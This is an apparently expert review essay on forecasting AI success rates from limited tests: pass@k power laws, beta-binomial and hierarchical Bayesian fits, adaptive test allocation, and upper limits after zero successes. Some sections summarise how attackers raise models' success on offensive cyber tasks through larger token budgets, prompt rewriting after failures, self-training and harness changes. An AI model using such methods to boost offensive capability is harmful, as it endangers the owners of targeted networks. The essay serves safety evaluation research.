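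Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived this tail by assuming that a model has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. He gave the beta distribution to the failure rate instead of the success rate, so his β corresponds to α here. Fitting the formula to published results from several language models on mathematics and programming problems gave an exponent of about 0.35. At that exponent, cutting average failure to a tenth takes about 720 times as many attempts. Levi also multiplied the curve by a ceiling, the highest pass@k a model can reach, because real models have not memorised everything.

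The power law does not depend on the beta distribution as such. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of success rates behaves like C p^(b − 1) near zero, for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b).

They also proved the converse. If the average follows such a power law, then under mild regularity conditions the density near zero must be a power law with exponent b − 1. Their result agrees with the formula above, because −log(pass@k) is almost equal to 1 − pass@k when pass@k is close to 1, and b equals α for a beta distribution.

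After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. Under Beta(0.5, 9.5), 11% of tasks have a success rate below one in a thousand, and 9.6% are still unsolved after a thousand attempts. How fast the average improves therefore depends on how success rates are distributed near zero. If they are spread evenly there, the average failure rate falls as 1/k. If every task has a success rate above some fixed minimum, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially rather than as a power law, as happened with Llama 3 8B.

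With this result, forecasters can judge whether to expect a power law without relying on how the curve looks. It also shows that their data are weakest for the tasks that determine the result at large k. With n attempts per task, nearly all tasks with success rates far below 1/n show zero successes. Schaeffer and colleagues handled this by counting the tasks in the lowest bin and choosing a distribution that put the same number there. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the averages, which needed 100 to 10,000 times as much computing to match it.

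### A test against 10,000 attempts per problem

Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer and Levi, asked how well the results of a small test predict those of a large one. The most common method estimates pass@k for every k the data allow, plots log pass@k against log k, and extends a straight line through the points. They list four faults in this method.

- The points on the plot are not independent. On any one problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others, so a hundred points may contain no more information than one count.
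- The points are not equally precise, although ordinary regression treats them as if they were. For a problem with a true rate of 1% and 100 attempts, the standard error is 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100.
- Some sets of problems do not follow a power law.
- Where a power law does hold, it may hold only at large k. At small k other terms can dominate, and the line then follows the wrong one.

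Even with perfect data, the line can be badly wrong. Under Beta(0.5, 9.5), pass@k is 5% at one attempt and 31% at ten. A line through those two points predicts 188% at a hundred attempts, when the true figure is 71%. In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, regression also often predicted success rates above 100%, and they had to cap the predictions at 100% before measuring the error.

Kazdan and colleagues' own method estimates α and β directly from the counts by maximum likelihood, as described above. It also assigns each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they proved that the best share of attempts for a problem with success rate p is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1). That expression is largest at p = 1/(2k), so to predict results at k = 1,000 attempts, testers should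 concentrate on problems that the system solves about once in 2,000 tries. The forecast is the same whether the system solves an easy problem 25% or 75% of the time.

In an invented example, half the problems have a success rate of 30% and half are impossible, so pass@k approaches 50%. With the same number of attempts at every problem, the method cannot distinguish impossible problems from very hard ones, so it predicts too much success. The error shrinks quickly when the method puts most attempts into the unsolved half. If nearly all the problems are hard, the two ways of allocating attempts are almost the same, so there is little to gain. Kazdan and colleagues say that they had difficulty separating the benefit of the allocation rule from that of the better fit on their real datasets.

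For the main test, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 128 items, drawn from programming contests, school mathematics competitions and harmful requests. They gave each method a small part of the record, used it to predict pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts, and compared the predictions with the full record. The beta-binomial method came closest across the models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The earlier method of Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, which Kazdan and colleagues attribute to its bins distorting the fitted distribution.

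They give exact errors only for a test on synthetic data, which used a total of 256 attempts on 64 problems to forecast results at 1,000 attempts. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Method | Equal attempts per problem | More attempts at hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Earlier fit with bins | 17 | 5 |

These figures make the method look better than it is. The success rates in this test were uniform between 0 and 1, or Beta(1, 1), so the beta-binomial model was exactly right. The target was also easy, because pass@1,000 is 99.9% under that distribution. The comparison with real records is better evidence, although those attempts came from the same systems and prompts that the method had sampled.

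Kazdan and colleagues concede that if the true distribution is not a beta, their prediction can settle on the wrong value even with unlimited data. They also note that 10,000 attempts per problem cannot reveal success rates below about one in 10,000, and that leading AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than they could test.

### Uncertainty about α and β

The maximum-likelihood method uses the best-fitting α and β as if they were known. A small test often leaves them uncertain, and the uncertainty matters most for large numbers of attempts. The three distributions below all have a mean of 5%:

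| Distribution of success rates | Pass@20 | Pass@1,000 | Tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.25, 4.75) | 35% | 74% | 26% |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 44% | 90% | 9.6% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 51% | 98% | 1.9% |

If Beta(0.5, 9.5) is correct and a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the results would typically favour it over Beta(1, 19) by odds of only about 3 to 1. Yet the predicted number of tasks still unsolved after a thousand attempts at each differs fivefold between the two distributions.

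A hierarchical Bayesian model gives α and β a probability distribution. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with the mean μ = α/(α + β) and the strength ν = α + β, which are easier to have opinions about. The paper applies the model to groups of tasks, such as programming in Python and programming in C++. Each group's success rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters μν and (1 − μ)ν. The mean μ has a beta distribution, and ν has a gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers. Because groups in the same field share μ and ν, results from one group inform the estimates for the others.

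The beta distribution describes real variation between tasks, which would remain even if testers had unlimited data. The distribution over μ and ν describes uncertainty that shrinks with more data. More attempts per task reduce this uncertainty only up to a point, after which the tester needs more tasks, because α and β would remain uncertain even if the success rates on 15 tasks were known exactly. Each trial of a simulation should use the same values of μ and ν for all the tasks.

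The distribution over μ and ν is a choice, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give each of its parameters a range and report the lowest and highest results that the ranges allow. Their example is a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10, where α and β can each be anything from 1 to 3 before the tosses. The estimated chance of heads then runs from 29% to 43%, and more tosses would narrow that range. They print a narrower range, 31% to 38%, which does not follow from the limits on α and β.

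AISI's own hierarchical software, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), models the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of effects such as which AI system made the attempt, the task's subject and how much reasoning the system did. Effects at the same level can share a distribution, so the model pools information across tasks, subjects and systems. Luettgau and colleagues designed it partly for tests with fewer than 20 data points, since a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

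Proponents of this view criticise the usual practice of averaging the repeated attempts at each task before any analysis. Averaging removes the variation between attempts, so a task with three attempts looks as well measured as one with thirty. It also encourages testers to compare a single number with a threshold. If a developer treats a score above 25% as a cause for concern, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% fall on opposite sides of the line but mean almost the same thing. A distribution for the success rate instead gives the probability that the system is above the threshold.

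It is less clear how much the added complexity improves the estimates. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simple confidence intervals and two forms of the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate error. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the better form of bootstrap. This stability doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because an estimate that depends heavily on its prior will also be stable. The US standards agency NIST found that a related kind of model gave estimates of average accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, and measured the uncertainty more efficiently when its assumptions held. The model relies on more assumptions than the simpler methods, but testers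 can check some of them.

### Which tasks to run next, and when to stop

Testers can also use a distribution for each success rate to see where another attempt would be most useful. Three recent methods do this to answer different questions, and only some of the answers help with forecasts for many attempts.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k as a way of ranking models. Its method starts with a uniform prior for the success rate on each question, updates it with the results, and reports the average over questions with an interval around it. Testers add attempts until the interval is narrow enough, and rank one model above another only if their intervals do not overlap. With this prior, the method always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy does. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the method needed 44 attempts per question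 on average to settle on the final order of 11 models, while pass@k needed about 70.

That comparison is weaker evidence against pass@k than it appears. Hariri and colleagues took the ranking by average accuracy after 80 attempts as the correct one, so if two models' true pass@8 scores put them in the opposite order, that would count as an error. Their method measures average success well, but a system with a lower average can still do better over many attempts. The uniform prior also suits hard tasks poorly. After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the estimated success rate is 8.3%, compared with 2.5% with a Beta(0.5, 9.5) prior based on other tasks.

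Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate how many prompts in a set have a success rate above some threshold, such as 95%. After every run, they calculate which prompt's next result should most reduce the uncertainty in that number, and run that prompt. On household tasks in a simulated environment and on questions that required web searches, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than treating all prompts equally. It helped little on a set of harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

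The best prompt to run therefore depends on the purpose of the test. Kher and colleagues focus on prompts whose success rates could be above or below the threshold, while Kazdan and colleagues focus on problems with almost no successes. A test that is efficient for the first purpose could involve very little effort on the tasks that determine pass@1,000.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes AISI's software for ending tests early. The software stops testing a task, or a whole group of tasks, when the interval for the success rate is narrower than a width the tester chooses. As a fallback, it can stop when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Pilditch set the width at 5 percentage points and used nine combinations of model and test, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. He ran all the attempts and noted where the software would have stopped. Stopping there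 would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the average score by 0.6 percentage points.

Early stopping is risky when success is rare, because a run of failures gives a narrow interval around a rate near zero. When measured performance is below 1%, the software therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, which delays stopping. None of the nine combinations scored low enough to trigger this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately. Even with the safeguard, the software is designed to estimate the average precisely, and a precise average of 5% does not show how many tasks have success rates near one in a thousand.

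Pilditch also reports that, in simulations with moderate variation between tasks, intervals that should have contained the true average 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

For groups of tasks with pass-or-fail scores, he uses a bell curve for the log-odds of success instead of a beta distribution, because the computation was more reliable. The choice may hardly matter for an average, but it matters a great deal for many attempts. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as Beta(0.5, 9.5) gives nearly the same pass@20, within about 3 percentage points. After 1,000 attempts, however, under 1% of tasks remain unsolved with the bell curve, compared with 9.6% with the beta distribution. As the success probability p approaches zero, the bell curve's density falls faster than any power of p, so by the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues it does not produce a power law.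 Ten attempts per task would give little evidence about which shape is right.

### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

All these models assume that attempts at the same task are independent. But people who use AI agents often let the system read its error messages, keep notes and try again. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues concede that long conversations and agents with memory need a different kind of model, in which the chance of success depends on what has already happened.

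The best defence of this view is to define an attempt broadly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count a whole series of related prompts as one task, and assume that the next task starts in a new session with no memory of the last. This allows any amount of learning within an attempt, as long as nothing carries over to the next. AISI's ten runs at "The Last Ones" fit this definition, although a model fitted to them cannot predict the result of a longer run.

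Levi offers a version in which attempts are correlated. He replaces the number of attempts k with an effective number

k_eff = 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ),

where κ measures how quickly further attempts lose their value. If κ is 0, every attempt counts in full. If κ is 1, a thousand attempts are worth only about 7.5 independent ones, and the chance of at least one success on a task with a 5% rate is 32% instead of nearly 100%. Levi presents this as a description of the curve, not as an account of how the correlation arises. It can't represent a system that learns, because every later attempt in the formula adds less than the one before it, whereas an attempt that builds on useful notes may be more likely to succeed.

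Levi found that this version fitted the published averages well, even though it gives every task the same success rate. A curve of average pass@k therefore cannot show whether the slow improvement comes from differences between tasks or from correlated attempts. Testers can distinguish the two by repeating attempts at each task. If a system starts afresh each time and solves some tasks nine times in ten and others never, the tasks differ. Testers can also look for learning by running a fixed number of attempts at every task and comparing the first with the last. Independent attempts have the same average success rate at every position in the sequence, so if the tenth succeeds clearly more often than the first, the beta-binomial is the wrong model.

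## The view that untried methods and larger budgets matter more than sampling error

Kazdan and colleagues' forecasts apply to one system with fixed prompts and a fixed budget per attempt, but an attacker can change the prompts, tools and budget. Evaluators who stress this regard the interval around a measured success rate as a minor part of the uncertainty, because it covers only the error at one point on one curve. An attacker can move further along that curve by spending more, or reach a higher curve with a better method.

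Whether the confidence interval is minor depends on the number of runs. At an observed rate of 30%, ten runs give a 95% interval 58 percentage points wide, which could hide the effect of almost any change of method. About 30 runs bring the width below 37 points, which is how much the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moved in September 2026 when testers changed the software around it. About 250 runs bring it below 12 points, roughly what larger budgets added on a set of hard mathematics problems. More runs narrow the interval further but don't change the gain from a new method or a larger budget, so they strengthen the argument.

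### Larger budgets

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on its two simulated networks. The number of completed steps rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, and AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

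Newer models made a bigger difference than larger budgets. At 10 million tokens, the average on "The Last Ones" rose from 1.7 of 32 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. A further 59% gain from a larger budget would raise 9.8 steps to about 16. But an attacker can buy more tokens today without waiting for a better model. On the industrial network, even the newest models averaged at most 1.4 of 7 steps.

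AISI found a similar pattern on narrower tasks, such as breaking into a program to find a hidden piece of text. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' cyber skills, each raised their usual token limits, AISI to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so almost any attacker could afford the extra effort.

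Eight per cent of about 70 tasks is only five or six, and AISI concedes that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. Someone who thinks sampling error matters more could object that some of these late successes were luck. A task with a 10% success rate at a smaller budget has a 59% chance of going unsolved in five runs, so more short runs might have solved it as well as longer ones.

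*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers, reports a comparison that could settle this. The researchers used the same total number of tokens for either one long run or ten runs a tenth as long. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the ten short runs did better only once the total reached about 9 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, they needed at least 23 million. Below those totals one long run did better, so its advantage can't come from having more chances. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs even at the full 10 million tokens. A beta-binomial model fitted to short runs would miss the gain from a longer run, because it describes only the results of repeating short ones.

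The token budget also changes how fast progress appears. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the best current models, this length rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

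### What an attacker can change

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, covers changes of method as well as budget. It describes five things an attacker can do even without outside help: make more attempts, allow more rounds of action within each attempt, have the model rewrite its prompt after a failure, train it further on its own successes, or have it redesign the workflow it runs in.

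Wei and colleagues limited themselves to 8 hours of computing on one H100, a common data-centre chip, at a cost of less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model whose weights anyone can download, and tested it mainly on 36 security puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The standard set-up solved 58% of these in a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised that rate by more than 40%, to above 81%.

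Part of that gain comes from making several attempts, which the pass@k formula predicts. More importantly, rewriting the prompt beat repeating it over the same number of attempts. After each failure, the model was given a record of the failed attempt and earlier prompt changes, and then wrote a new version. This took only one extra model call per attempt. Pass@k from independent attempts therefore understates what an attacker could achieve with a method that takes almost no skill.

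Thirty-six puzzles are a small sample. At a success rate of 58%, the choice of puzzles alone could put the average off by up to 16 points in either direction. The comparison between the methods is more precise than either method's average, because both faced the same puzzles.

Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 successful runs from a separate set of 54 practice puzzles. Five passes through these runs improved results on the test puzzles for every number of attempts they tried. Ten passes raised the success rate of a single attempt on the practice puzzles, but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts, because the model's attempts had become more alike.

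These puzzles also let an attacker start again from the same position after every failure. Where a failed attempt locks an account or alerts a defender, Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one try, which rules out repetition and prompt rewriting. The attacker can still train the model or redesign its workflow beforehand, but this takes a set of practice targets and more computing, so a small budget yields a smaller gain. The gain of more than 40% is best read as evidence about targets that an attacker can copy and study offline.

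### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and a system's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for the same model on the same private games with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it grows too long.

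| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize reports no confidence interval or number of repeated runs, but we can calculate how large the sampling error could be. If each game's score lies between 0 and 100%, the largest possible standard deviation for an average of 62.7% is 48 points, which would require every game to score either 0 or 100%. Even with only 25 games, the size of the public demonstration set, the 95% interval would extend about 19 points either side of the average. The best scores on the two harnesses differ by 37 points, and the gap at low reasoning effort is 80 points.

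Smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret. On the Standard harness, the model scored 18 points higher with no reasoning than with low effort. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether this is noise or a real effect of the setting.

More spending does not explain the gap between the harnesses, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. Reasoning effort greatly affected success on one harness and barely affected it on the other, so a success-versus-effort curve from the Standard harness would not have predicted the curve on the Provider Adapter.

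OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier for an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the company turned on the same two features, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that these features improve performance.

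Which score to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize compares models on the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol mixed the two harnesses. Astra leads by 55 points on the Standard harness, and the other 37 points come from the change of harness. Someone forecasting what Astra's users can do needs the higher figure, because those users have access to the features that produced it.

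### Where more effort buys little

These examples come from games and computer security, where extra effort and better software greatly improved results. The gains elsewhere are smaller. In the June 2026 paper, AISI's researchers ran six models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task both with and without feedback on whether an answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the one testers usually allow.

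| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
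| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks, because the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the gain amounts to about one and a half of them. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small mostly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI reports that raising a smaller budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved results on software tasks by about 25%.

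HealthBench is the exception, because all six models stopped improving within the usual budget and more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. AISI thinks extra effort helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an exploit succeeds, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

Comparing results with and without feedback supports this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the models submit further answers added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they did not. A person who doesn't know the answer to an expert question can't provide that feedback, so the larger figure overstates what most users would get. An attacker on a network gets the feedback automatically, so gains measured in cyber tests are poor evidence about chemical or biological misuse, where checking is slow.

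Even the plateau on HealthBench is specific to one method. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that dividing the same 10 million tokens among ten separate runs raised the share of questions with at least one good answer, meaning one that scored above the median of all runs, from 50% to 78%. To benefit from this, a user would have to pick out the good answer, and the models were unreliable judges, since they sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one later in the same run. The paper leaves open whether the plateau reflects a lack of medical knowledge, the automatic grading or the simple scaffolding.

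Older models also stop improving sooner as the budget grows. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the rest. On "The Last Ones", Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stalled with few steps completed, while the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview levelled off near the top of the scale. So a forecaster can't take the gain from a tenfold budget on one model and add it to another model's score. But if the pattern continues, the next model's gain from a larger budget is more likely to exceed that of today's models than to fall short of it.

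### Drawing out an ability or creating one

Another objection concerns what should count as a method. If an attacker trains a model on new material and the model then succeeds, the original test may have been right about the original model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a distinction based on a model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a finite budget. Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that adds to the set is creation.

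Their argument rests on a formula for a common kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If p₀ is a response's original probability, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best trained model gives the response a probability proportional to

p₀ × exp(R/β).

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of success by e^10, or about 22,000. This raises a success rate of one in a thousand to 96%, but a rate of one in a billion only to 0.002%. A tester who had made a thousand attempts with the original model would have had a 63% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, even though the jump from 0.1% to 96% may look like a new ability.

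Li and Liu call this case tail reweighting. They distinguish it from plainer elicitation, in which training steadies something the model already does reliably. Two other kinds of behaviour are harder to obtain. The model could reach some only through a series of unlikely steps, which search or tools may help it complete. Others are entirely out of its reach, and it can acquire them only from new information. The name of the training method does not determine which case applies. Imitating a stronger model's solutions can bring in new information, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what was already there.

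On this view, the self-training in the Princeton study looks like elicitation, because the model learned only from its own successful runs. Wei and colleagues excluded outside knowledge because including it would have made it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model.

Li and Liu accept that the line between drawing out an old ability and training in a new one moves with the budget. A tester who makes a hundred attempts is unlikely to see a behaviour that appears once in a million, but an attacker who makes ten million probably will. The distinction matters for deciding what a developer should answer for and for explaining why a score rose. It matters much less to a network owner, who is equally exposed in either case. The better test for forecasting harm is whether the likely attackers would have the resources to use the method.

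### Separating a method's effect from noise

To measure a method's effect, testers need to run every method on every task several times, which statisticians call a *crossed* design. Suppose that they compare two methods on T tasks with R runs of each method per task. Differences in difficulty between tasks cancel, because both methods face the same ones. The variance of the difference between the methods' average scores is

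2 × [V_fit/T + V_run/(T × R)].

V_run is the variance between runs under the same conditions, and V_fit measures how much a method's advantage varies between tasks. More runs per task reduce only the sampling error from V_run, while more tasks reduce the error from both.

With V_run at 0.15 and V_fit at 0.02, running each method once on each of 20 tasks gives a standard error of 13 points, too large to detect most of the gains above. Five runs per task reduce it to 7 points, but more runs on the same 20 tasks can't bring it below 4.5. Spreading the same 100 runs per method over 100 tasks gives 6 points. But with only one run per task, the testers couldn't tell whether a method helps on particular tasks or was just lucky there, so they need some repeat runs.

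Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) used such a design in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* on four scientific tasks, including estimating galaxies' distances from images. In each task, an AI agent had access to a specialised model. The researchers varied how much the agent knew about that model, how it reasoned, how firmly it was instructed in its prompt to check its work, its time limit and the size of its language model. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on each task.

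Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same combination of choices. Chance therefore affected a single run's score slightly more than all five choices together, which is a reason not to dismiss sampling error. Averaging five runs would cut the variance from chance to a fifth, well below the variance due to the choices.

Information had the largest effect of the five. Changing it from the least to the most favourable level changed the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between identical runs, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 times for the time limit. More time helped when the agent had enough information or a large enough model. Otherwise, it mostly led the agent to submit a poor answer instead of none. The time limits ranged only from 5 to 20 minutes, a narrow range compared with AISI's tenfold increases in tokens.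 When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered more than information. So the ranking of methods can change with the model, as the gain from a larger budget does.

Most public test results come from less complete designs. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed almost 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds with many combinations missing. They measured how reliably the scores rank the models themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise this reliability by at most about 0.10, because testers had tried each model with only a few scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Doubling the number of scaffolds from two to four would raise it to about 0.27, by their formula. However, two scaffolds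 give only a very rough estimate of how much scaffolds matter, and the intervals around these figures are wide.

Averages over many models can also hide large effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a crossed test of six models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 results. The scaffold by itself accounted for about half a per cent of the variance. Yet for one DeepSeek model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changing the scaffold moved the score by as much as 47.5 points. The average is a poor guide for an attacker who can try several scaffolds on a chosen model, because that attacker cares about the largest effect.

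Searching for the largest effect brings noise back in, because the method that scores best in a test does so partly by luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that switching among four scaffolds moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 27 points, or four tasks. The noise in a single trial was 13 points. With 15 tasks and a success rate of two thirds, chance alone could separate the best and worst of four equally good scaffolds by about 25 points on average, so this test is not evidence that the scaffolds differ.

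Testers can avoid this error by choosing the best method on one set of tasks and measuring its gain on another. Wei and colleagues did this only in part. They used the practice puzzles to train the model and guide the search for better workflows, but they used the test puzzles to pick the best result for each kind of freedom, so luck may account for some of the gain of more than 40%. For untested methods, forecasters have to rely on a prior based on earlier gains.

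## What can be concluded when no attempt has succeeded

Tests for dangerous capabilities often end without a success. If a system fails a task in all ten attempts, evaluators still have to judge how it would do over the hundreds or thousands of attempts attackers might make.

Researchers disagree about what can be concluded from ten failures. Some hold that they justify only an upper limit on the success rate. Setting this limit requires few assumptions, but after a small test it rules out very little. Others estimate the rate from indirect evidence, such as how often the system completes part of the task or how much probability the model assigns to the output in question. These estimates are much more precise, but early methods often gave figures that were too low.

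Either way, the result applies only to the system and elicitation method the testers used, as the newer Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower" showed.

### The limit that failures alone support

The usual 95% upper limit is the success rate p at which the chance that n independent attempts all fail falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all ten attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26%, because at any higher rate ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 26%, since that claim would require a prior. The limit is also not an estimate of the rate, because much lower rates, such as one in a billion, fit ten failures better.

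A shortcut comes from taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Failed attempts | Exact 95% limit on p | Rule of three | Limit on the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts |
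|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The last column follows from the pass@k formula. If the success rate equals the limit, the chance that k further attempts all fail is 0.05^(k/n), which depends only on the ratio of future attempts to past failures. If the tester has seen as many failures as the attacker will make attempts, the tester can conclude only that the attacker's chance of success is below 95%. To bring that limit below 1%, the tester needs about 298 failures for every future attempt, or nearly 30,000 failures for a campaign of 100 attempts. At $10 per attempt, the average cost of a long run in AISI's narrower cyber tests, that would cost about $300,000 for one task.

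Littlewood and Strigini made the same complaint about software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), arguing that engineers need an impractical number of tests to demonstrate a very small failure probability by testing alone. The first camp accepts this as a limit of small tests and holds that a tester who wants a stronger claim should run more tests.

Even the loose upper limit of 26% on the success rate assumes that the ten attempts are independent. If a broken tool caused all ten failures, they count as one failure, and the limit rises to 95%.

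### How much the prior decides

A tester has to say how plausible each success rate was before the test in order to turn ten failures into a probability. Three common choices give very different forecasts. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Jeffreys' prior, a standard default, is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. The third choice puts half the weight on a rate of exactly zero, where the system can't do the task at all, and spreads the other half evenly.

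| Prior | Next attempt succeeds, after 0 of 10 | At least one success in the next 100, after 0 of 10 | At least one success in the next 100, after 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.3% | 90% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 4.5% | 70% | 29% |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 0.7% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

Under the uniform prior, the chance that k more attempts all fail after n failures is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After ten failures, the chance that the next hundred attempts all fail is therefore 11/111, which leaves about a 90% chance of at least one success. The third prior starts with even odds that the task is possible, and the tester updates those odds first. Ten failures are certain if the task is impossible and have a probability of 1/11 if the rate is uniform, so the odds become 11 to 1 against. The chance that the task is possible is then 1/12, and multiplying it by 90% gives a 7.5% chance of success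 in the next hundred attempts. This forecast cannot exceed 1/12, or about 8.3%, however many more attempts the attacker makes.

As failures accumulate, the gap between these forecasts shrinks in percentage points, but their ratio grows. The forecast from the uniform prior is 12 times the forecast from the prior with a point mass at zero after ten failures, and 102 times after a hundred.

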